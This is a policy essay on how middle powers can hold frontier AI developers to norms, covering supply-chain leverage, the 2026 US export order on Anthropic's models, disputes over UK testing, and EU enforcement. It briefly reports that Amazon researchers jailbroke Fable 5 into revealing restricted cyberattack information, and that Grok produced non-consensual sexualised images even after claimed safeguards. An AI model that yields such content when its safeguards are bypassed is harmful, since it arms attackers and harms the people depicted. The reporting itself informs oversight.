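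Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their purchases in chosen fields, such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and open the tenders to each other's suppliers. The aim is to build up alternatives to American and Chinese companies. Governments could use the same tenders to set common safety terms for all suppliers, including American ones.

World Trade Organization procurement rules limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers, but they have security exceptions. A term that applies to every bidder is also easier to defend than one that excludes American companies. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add criteria other than price to public purchases of cloud and AI services, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many purchasing decisions.

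### Which assets matter in which future

The value of these assets depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) sets out four scenarios, based on whether frontier progress is fast or slow and whether the "frontier premium" is large or small. The premium is the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, such as open-weight models.

In Carnegie's "Chokepoint World" scenario, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies build systems that others cannot copy, and the United States can ration them and has reason to. A middle power's best strategy may then be to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off. In the table, the positions of the other three scenarios are inferred from their names, and the strategies beside them are inferred from the pace of progress and the size of the gap.

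| Progress | Gap | Carnegie's name | What would help a middle power most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Something the United States cannot easily replace |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Negotiated access, with time to build alternatives |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Quick adoption and strong defences against misuse |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Good use of AI from several competing suppliers |

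A government can credibly threaten to ban a model only while users have a good substitute. When the gap between the model and its alternatives is large, the government needs some other leverage over the developer or Washington. A small gap also creates a problem, because many of the cheap alternatives are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

Recent evidence, including AISI's measurements of hacking ability, points to fast progress. The gap between the leading models and their imitators is harder to judge. In June 2026, Leicht put it at about four months and expected it to grow, because companies that hide their best models are harder to imitate. If he is right, middle powers are heading towards the scenario in which market conditions are weakest.

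Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that chokepoints are useful in almost every future and most useful in the dangerous ones. But few governments can create one in time. Taiwan's position in chips, for example, goes back to investments in the early 1980s. A more practical policy is to keep what a country already has, such as by reviewing foreign takeovers. Chatham House treats Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, as a strategic loss for Britain that such a review might have prevented.

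### Whether to threaten, share or align

People who want middle powers to have more leverage disagree about whether they should use it openly. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers keep control over the most important parts of their AI systems and accept relying on others for the rest. They would pool computing power and share other expensive work, such as large training runs and testing. Each country would still control its own applications and could keep buying American and Chinese technology.

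Brookings argues that middle powers should not treat their supply positions as "instruments of pressure", because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Washington could add conditions to licences for AI chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security ties against middle powers. Even Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

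Brookings and Leicht are closer than they seem. Brookings also wants Washington to see that the dependence is mutual, and hopes this will encourage restraint. That works only if American officials think the supplies could stop. Brookings would leave the threat unspoken, which is wise in ordinary times, but officials may then underestimate it in a crisis.

Chatham House offers four options, and does not insist on collective action:

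- Specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with lithography.
- Align with the United States or China in return for access and protection.
- Share resources and negotiate as a group, as EU members do.
- Hedge by combining several countries' technology, as Japan does, and keep the ability to switch.

The United Arab Emirates aligned with the United States, giving up hopes of full independence in AI in exchange for American models and a large data centre project, and it used its money and energy supplies to get good terms. But an aligned country may have to accept its partner's standards even where it would prefer others. Alignment is the least promising option for holding companies to norms, because the country gains access by giving up much of its freedom to object.

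Hedging keeps that freedom, but a government needs contracts that let it move data and software between suppliers, and engineers who can make the parts work together. A ministry that has practised switching models can credibly threaten to drop a developer. Sharing offers smaller countries some of the same protection, because pressure on one member becomes a problem for all of them.

Leicht ranks his strategies from most to least realistic. Data centre deals come first. Ownership of bottlenecks is second, and these include chip supplies as well as the factories and laboratories needed to make and test what AI designs. Last is an allied frontier developer, which would cost about $500 billion over four years and which Leicht does not expect treasuries to fund. More than half the money would go on American chips and the buildings to house them, so a project meant to escape dependence would start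 with a very large purchase from Nvidia.

### Whether a coalition would hold

GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. In *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, Marks answers similar doubts by arguing that the United States and China both still rely on supplies that other countries control. Both points can be true, because middle powers may hold valuable assets and still fail to agree on how to use them.

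Joint action also works differently for chokepoints than for markets. Ten small markets add up to a large one if they share a rule, but the Netherlands can stop exports of EUV lithography machines on its own. It needs partners mainly to share the losses from retaliation. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the bloc answer economic pressure on one member with tariffs or limits on public contracts, and no single government can veto a finding of coercion. The instrument does not cover Japan, South Korea or Canada.

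A simple calculation, with illustrative figures, shows why a coalition should avoid needing every member. Suppose a joint threat involves five governments, and each has an 80% chance of standing firm when Washington offers it a separate deal. If the threat needs all five, the chance of success is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If any four are enough, it rises to:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 74%

The calculation assumes that each government decides independently, but one defection would encourage others, so the real chances are probably worse. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a project that Washington opposed, because they depend on the United States for security. He suggests that members commit money they cannot take back. Brookings proposes giving members access in proportion to their contributions and deciding major spending by supermajority, so that no single government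 could block it.

The United States already leads a coalition, Pax Silica, to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. Its 24 signatories in September 2026 included Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June after France had initially opposed the move. Brookings takes the dispute as evidence that Europe is divided, and concludes that middle powers side with Washington by default when they have no framework of their own.

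A wider group of 35 countries signed an American declaration on "AI opportunity" in June (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). They included Japan, Australia and South Korea (Fortune, *The US government wants allies to pick a side*, 2026). In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to all 35. According to the draft, countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

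The Jerusalem Post reported that the draft had no date and that Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it or change it first. But the State Department took the same position publicly in October, saying that countries could not be trusted partners while taking a substantial part in rival initiatives, according to Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026).

Pax Silica's obvious rival is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping launched in Shanghai in July with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* contrasts Pax Silica, which provides access to investment and shared controls, with China's promotion of models that anyone can download. But Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its own leading models, so joining its organisation may not guarantee supply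 either.

The draft letter's wording worries Brookings because it did not name China. American officials could also call an independent alliance of Europe, Japan and South Korea "duplicative". A coalition meant to reduce dependence on Washington might therefore first have to ask whether Washington would tolerate it.

Kazakhstan tested the demand for exclusivity by joining Pax Silica on 25 June (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026) and becoming a founding member of the Chinese organisation three weeks later. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity. This year it signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia, and Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion there in 2025.

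Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan pushed back when news of the draft letter broke, according to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). In late October Kazakhstan was still in both groups. A country with something both sides want can evidently refuse to choose between them, at least for a few months. Kazakhstan has used its position to attract investment and gain a voice in standards, but it has not visibly changed how any developer behaves.

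American allies have less room to manoeuvre. In November ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a Pax Silica agreement against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Britain, Japan and South Korea among the signatories, the three countries Leicht thought least likely to join a rival project. The list does not include the EU or Kazakhstan.

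Pax Silica could still be useful to a middle-power coalition. Its members already meet, and most share an interest in keeping access to American models. They could jointly ask for notice before any future cut-off, which would not create a "duplicative" body. Washington could refuse, but the initiative exists to secure the cooperation of the suppliers making the request.

### Whether secure access weakens enforcement

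A government that has won guaranteed access to new models may fear losing it if it confronts the developer. Suppose South Korea hosts a developer's data centres and gets every new model on the day Americans do, and the developer then hides a serious incident. The Korean science ministry could order the developer to stop the violation, but the trade and defence ministries would worry about losing access to the next model and ask for the matter to be raised privately instead. Sceptics therefore expect the second stage, in which middle powers press for norms, to be repeatedly postponed.

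Leicht thinks middle powers have little leverage over the United States and should not use it on regulation that would mostly benefit the rest of the world. A developer that found a rule burdensome could get the US government to oppose it. He would rather middle powers invest in defences against misuse and in their own economies.

But his own essay weakens the claim that safety norms mainly benefit others. He expects misuse to harm middle powers first, because their governments are less prepared and criminals will see their populations as rich targets. These countries will be less able to defend themselves without test results and incident reports, which show what new models can do and what has already gone wrong.

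Whether the sceptics' fear is justified also depends on what makes access secure. A government that relies on a promise from Washington has a reason to stay quiet. It can press harder if it has a second supplier, or an open-weight model that hospitals have already tested as a fallback, because it could manage without the first supplier. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management", a harsh but accurate term for the position of a regulator that cannot risk using its strongest power.

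But independent capability will take years. The EU's first AI "gigafactories", large publicly backed computing centres, are not due to start operating until about mid-2028, and Noetra plans its main robotics model for around 2030. Developers will release many models before then. Waiting would also repeat the mistake of host governments that negotiate only after companies have become part of the local economy.

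Middle powers would do better to ask for modest norms while they build leverage, and to write those norms into the deals that build it. A developer that badly needs electricity this year may accept a duty to report incidents as one term in a long contract, but it would resist the same duty much harder as a new law in 2029. In many governments, though, different officials are responsible for attracting data centres and for testing models, and they would have to talk before the government issued permits.

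## Can a home government close the channel?

A developer that signs a power contract in Canada or a testing agreement in London may not be free to honor it. Its home government can forbid it to share a model with foreigners, or ask it not to. The US government issued such a ban in June 2026 and made such a request in September, and Anthropic complied both times.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use its Mythos models to find and repair software flaws. About 50 had joined in April 2026. On 2 June the company added about 150 more in 15 countries, in industries such as power, healthcare and communications, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among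 the countries.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Britain's AISI had spent the weeks before the launch attacking those safeguards alongside US officials and private testers. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

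The approval lasted three days. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to reveal restricted information about cyberattacks, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

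The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its wording also covered the British officials who had just tested Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

Officials also worried about who was using Mythos 5. Citing the Washington Post, The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then gave access to about 50 more and took several days to name them. These included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. James's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identifies the company as SK Telecom, which denies any ties to China.

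| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US institutions, with wider access under discussion the day before |

### A private letter with worldwide reach

Export controls usually work through published rules. A company looks up its product and the destination, and applies for a licence if it needs one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations also let the Commerce Department privately send a single company a letter, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department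 has often used such letters to stop American companies from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers.

A government can use the device quickly because it needs no public notice. In June it took effect as soon as the letter arrived. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the government to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

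Mayer Brown identifies three ways in which the letter went further than earlier practice:

- It covered the model itself. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights.
- It counted remote use as an export. A customer in Seoul who types a question to Fable 5 never receives the weights, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software this way was not an export.
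- It applied to every foreigner in the world, although the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries.

Whether remote use of a model counts as an export matters most to middle powers. If it does, Washington can require a license for almost any foreign use of an American model, including a safety institute's tests. If it doesn't, the government needs a new law to do this, and a bill to grant that power was already before Congress.

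On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives questioned the order in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had skipped a legally required consultation, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. An American customer with employees in Canada also sued. The suit was still pending at the end of June, and Anthropic had obeyed the order throughout, even though it might not have been lawful. A company facing criminal penalties can hardly do otherwise, so a foreign partner has to plan for it to obey such an order before contesting it.

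Anthropic argued that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It said this order met none of those conditions.

### How the models came back

Britain asked for an exemption within days. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and that officials indicated any relaxation would more likely apply to all countries. Britain had the closest testing relationship with Anthropic of any government, and its officials had helped to check the model in question.

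Other governments did no better at first. Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the order disrupted those talks. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Brussels then negotiated over access with the White House, which The Next Web took as a sign that control lay with Washington (*Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Mark Carney blamed "overreliance on certain models" and told other countries to diversify (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026).

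At the G7 meeting on 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and said he had pleaded forcefully with Trump for access. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models could stop so suddenly, Newsday (2026) reported. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed supplying models to "trusted partners" abroad.

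Washington did adopt a list of trusted partners nine days later, but the partners were American. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it, but a French bank or a Japanese power company still could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

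OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 the same day to partners the US government had approved, after the government requested the limit without ordering it. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was slower to return abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said on 30 June that the company had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It was still coordinating with the US government on access for its other partners, American and foreign, even though the legal bar had been lifted that day. A short update on 1 July announced that access was restored but didn't specify which partners had it.

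### The dispute over British testing

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic explained that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model the same week, so the channel was still partly open.

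On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

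A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and the developers were "American companies". The first reason is defensible. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the country that sees it first can repair its own systems first, and each extra tester is another place the model could leak from. The second reason would justify withholding any American company's model from any foreign institute indefinitely.

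The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description in June of US and British testers working on Fable 5 in the same weeks before its launch. The official's claim could still be true if the Americans started first each time.

It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, and Kommersant, in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), both say it did. But Anthropic released that model about three weeks before anyone reported the request. Either the White House had asked earlier than the reports suggest, or Anthropic had held back because of what it thought Washington wanted. The second would be worse for Britain, because its ministers can at least lobby against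 a request they know about.

The White House cited no legal power, and the companies did not object, according to Kommersant. The companies had strong reasons to cooperate. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and had seen in June how quickly the Commerce Department could shut down its best products. OpenAI had already accepted an informal limit on GPT-5.6. A government may rarely need to use a legal power again after using it once.

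On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, and that AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The only reason reported is behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, Britain's AI minister, which Butcher and Kommersant both take from the Telegraph. Reuters also relied on the newspaper for the reversal, and got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Because the federal testing framework was still secret, British officials could not cite a rule that protected their access.

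### Penalties for a company's own limits

Washington can also discourage a developer from keeping a norm even if it leaves the developer's foreign sales alone. Early in 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. The International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* reports that two American legal scholars, Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein, saw the Pentagon's approach as the start of "a partial nationalisation of the AI industry".

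Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The designation was still in force in mid-November.

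The case did not concern foreigners, and the designation does not stop Anthropic from dealing with them. But it does make some promises that a middle power might want riskier for developers to make. Suppose Canada persuaded a developer to rule out certain military uses of its models everywhere. The Pentagon could treat that promise as it treated Anthropic's own limits, and the developer would have to weigh Canadian goodwill against American military contracts. A promise to report incidents or publish a safety framework would be much less risky, because it leaves American officials free to use the model as they like.

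The litigation also shows that a foreign partner can expect little help from American courts in an emergency. A hospital that loses its defensive software needs an answer within weeks, but nine months after the designation, the judges had not settled whether it was lawful.

### What Britain heard about broken cryptography

The most recent case concerns information rather than models. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that the two companies' unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping the methods secret.

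Britain learned of the discovery from the United States. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On 2 December, the National Security Agency had already urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards.

Telling few people made sense because a description of the attack would help criminals as much as defenders, and almost every country uses the same cryptography. But the route let Washington choose whom to warn and when. Britain could rely on its intelligence ties with the NSA, while a government without such ties depends on American or British officials deciding that it needs to know, even if its banks use the same algorithms.

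A duty to report incidents to host governments might not have changed this. The companies' models had made a discovery during testing, which most incident rules were not designed to cover, and neither company had suffered an accident or an attack. A middle power that wants such warnings would have to ask for them specifically and persuade Washington that it could keep them secret.

### Why Washington relented

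The US government lifted the June order after 18 days and reportedly dropped the September request within about three weeks after it became public. Whether middle powers can count on such reversals depends on why these two happened.

The official explanation for June is that Anthropic fixed the problem. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that in over 99% of cases this blocks the technique Amazon found. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the export restrictions to a fresh evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

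The fix probably mattered, but it explains only part of what happened. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the new classifier removed very little danger. The fix also doesn't explain well why Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first, to customers the government had approved. That order suggests officials cared at least as much about who had the strongest model as about the flaw in the public one.

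In return, Anthropic promised US agencies expanded early access to important new models, quick notice of serious attempts to bypass safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It made no such commitments to foreign governments. The September request that Americans test first looks like an extension of this deal, though no public document connects the two.

Commercial cost is also a plausible cause. The shutdown came a few days after Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, and it hit a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, many of them American. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the restrictions. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the signal to foreign buyers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI", the opposite of the administration's export policy. The German Marshall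 Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so foreign customers had an alternative.

Allied pressure looks like the weakest explanation for Washington's change of course in June. Britain's request failed outright, Macron's plea came nine days before a release that excluded foreign institutions, and foreign Glasswing partners came last. Allies may have strengthened the commercial argument, for example when Macron promised more money for France's own AI industry, but there is little sign that Washington acted because they asked.

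The October reversal is a better case for diplomacy. The September request had not stopped any launches, so American companies were losing little, and nobody reported a safeguard that needed fixing. British lobbying is the obvious remaining cause. But the evidence comes from one newspaper, and the request was temporary from the start, so US agencies may have just finished testing the September models. Trump's task force had begun to demand incident reports two days before the Telegraph's story, so the administration was already becoming more interested in safety for its own reasons.

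The two episodes suggest that allies can win back a favour that is easy for Washington to grant, but should not expect one that would cause it serious difficulty. Letting AISI test a model has little downside for Washington and may give American officials useful information. Exempting Britain from a national security order would have invited the same request from every other ally.

Lifting a restriction after a few weeks also helps testers much less than ordinary users. A Korean company that gets Fable 5 back on 1 July has lost 18 days of service. Once Mythos 5.1 was released, AISI had lost its chance to test the model beforehand, and Anthropic had launched it without any British findings to act on. New models appear every few weeks, so even a short restriction can cover several of them. Middle powers could reduce the damage by arranging for their testers to start work on a model months before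 launch, so that a late request from Washington would interrupt testing instead of preventing it.

The June shutdown also harmed Americans partly by accident, because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. Companies have good reasons to fix that before the next order, and Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to organisations it had checked. Once developers can cut off only foreigners, American customers will have much less reason to complain, and a ban could last much longer than 18 days.

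## Do companies comply, hold back products or leave the market?

When the US government stays out of a dispute, a developer can choose to comply with a foreign government's demand, keep a product out of that country, or stop doing business there. American developers have usually complied, sometimes after holding a product back for months, and no frontier developer has left a sizeable market over AI rules. But most of the demands concerned privacy or sexual images and cost little to meet. The EU began enforcing its rules on frontier safety only in August 2026, and in early December it was still requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

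### Italy and ChatGPT in 2023

The first test came at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. A fault had just let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for everyone in Italy.

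In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the order. That same week, OpenAI also gave users worldwide a new setting that kept their chats out of training.

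OpenAI's sales in Italy were too small to explain why it complied. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, the company complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the period concerned, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. OpenAI might have left if it had considered only current sales, but the same privacy law applied in the other 26 EU countries, and Europe's data protection authorities formed a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the Italian order. OpenAI also had good reason to expect much larger European sales later.

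The demands also required little of OpenAI, which had to write notices and build forms but did not have to retrain a model or delete its training data. The Garante let the service return without settling whether training on personal data was lawful. If it had insisted on deletion, it would have learned much more about what OpenAI would accept to stay in a market.

### Grok's sexualised images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met a much broader reaction in January 2026. Over the New Year, users of its social network, X, had been asking the chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and sometimes children, and the results appeared publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

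| Date in 2026 | What governments did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | | Limits Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| 12 January | Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation of X | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Announces that Grok on X will no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothes |
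| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| 26 January | European Commission opens a formal investigation of X | |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block, with conditions | |

The British government dismissed the change of 9 January, saying that it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The editing restriction five days later was more substantial and applied to all users worldwide. But X blocked the generation of new images of real people in underwear or swimwear only in countries where it was illegal. People in countries with a clear law therefore got more protection than people elsewhere, and X needed only a location check to tell them apart.

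It is hard to tell which government's actions led the company to change course. It made the main change four days after Indonesia's block, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, and on the same day that California, where xAI has offices, announced an investigation. That week the US Senate also passed a bill to let victims of such images sue. X was under pressure at home as well as abroad, unlike OpenAI in 2023. The two Asian blocks stand out because they had already cut off users. Both governments lifted them after the company described its new safeguards.

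When Reuters reporters later tested those safeguards by asking Grok for sexualised images of people who had not consented, Grok produced them in most attempts. A government that unblocks a service because of a letter from the company needs its own testers to check the letter's claims.

The EU moved more slowly, opening its formal investigation 12 days after X's main change. The investigation was under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But the EU's ban on AI systems that make such images, which took effect on 2 December, covers every company in the market, including those not involved in the scandal.

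### Who signed the EU's code

The closest thing to a record of compliance on frontier safety is the list of companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the requirements of the AI Act, which is binding. A company that refuses to follow the code has to show this some other way. Signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

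OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the full EU code of practice, as did Mistral and Cohere, developers from middle powers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. According to Outlook Business, xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta did not leave the EU, though, and the Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign (Kroet, 2025).

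Signing the code is weak evidence that a company changed what it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so signing its safety chapter committed them to continuing and extending work they had already begun. xAI's partial signature is more informative. It accepted duties on catastrophic risk but rejected the chapters on copyright and documentation, which suggests that safety rules were not its main worry about EU regulation. Copyright rules could affect the cost of every future model, and they would give useful evidence to people who are suing.

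### Products that Europeans got late

Companies have held products back from the EU several times. The table leaves out delays of only a few days.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No specific rule |
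| Meta's Llama models that handle images | September 2024 | Licence excludes users based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | April 2025 | EU competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific rule |

The stated reason for delaying a launch is best supported in the case of Google's chatbot, Bard. In June 2023, Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Google for the EU, said Google had not given it the privacy assessment it needed, and Google postponed a launch planned for that week. When Bard launched in the EU a month later, Google had added information for users and promised the regulator a further report, so the delay was a step towards compliance.

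In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to stop plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts. The next month Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It told Axios that the problem was privacy law, not the AI Act. Yet it planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law is almost the same, so it was apparently reacting more to how EU regulators applied the law than to the law itself. It may also have wanted to pressure them, since it was campaigning at the time for faster and more uniform decisions. In 2025 the Irish regulator let the training go ahead after Meta improved its notices and its objection form.

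Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the delay to Claude and Sora was due to regulation. Sora was also late in Britain, which has no general AI law. A company short of computing power may also launch in its home market first. Apple is not a frontier developer, and it complained about rules that make it open the iPhone to competitors.

None of these companies said that a safety test or a duty to report incidents had kept a model out of Europe. Apart from the restriction in Llama's licence, the delays lasted only months. Availability in 2026 is less clear, because in September the Commission would not say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The longest restrictions Europeans faced this year were on Anthropic's Mythos models, which Anthropic restricted first, out of caution, and the US government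 restricted later.

### Threats to leave

OpenAI has come closest to threatening an exit. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI signed the code that explains how to meet them.

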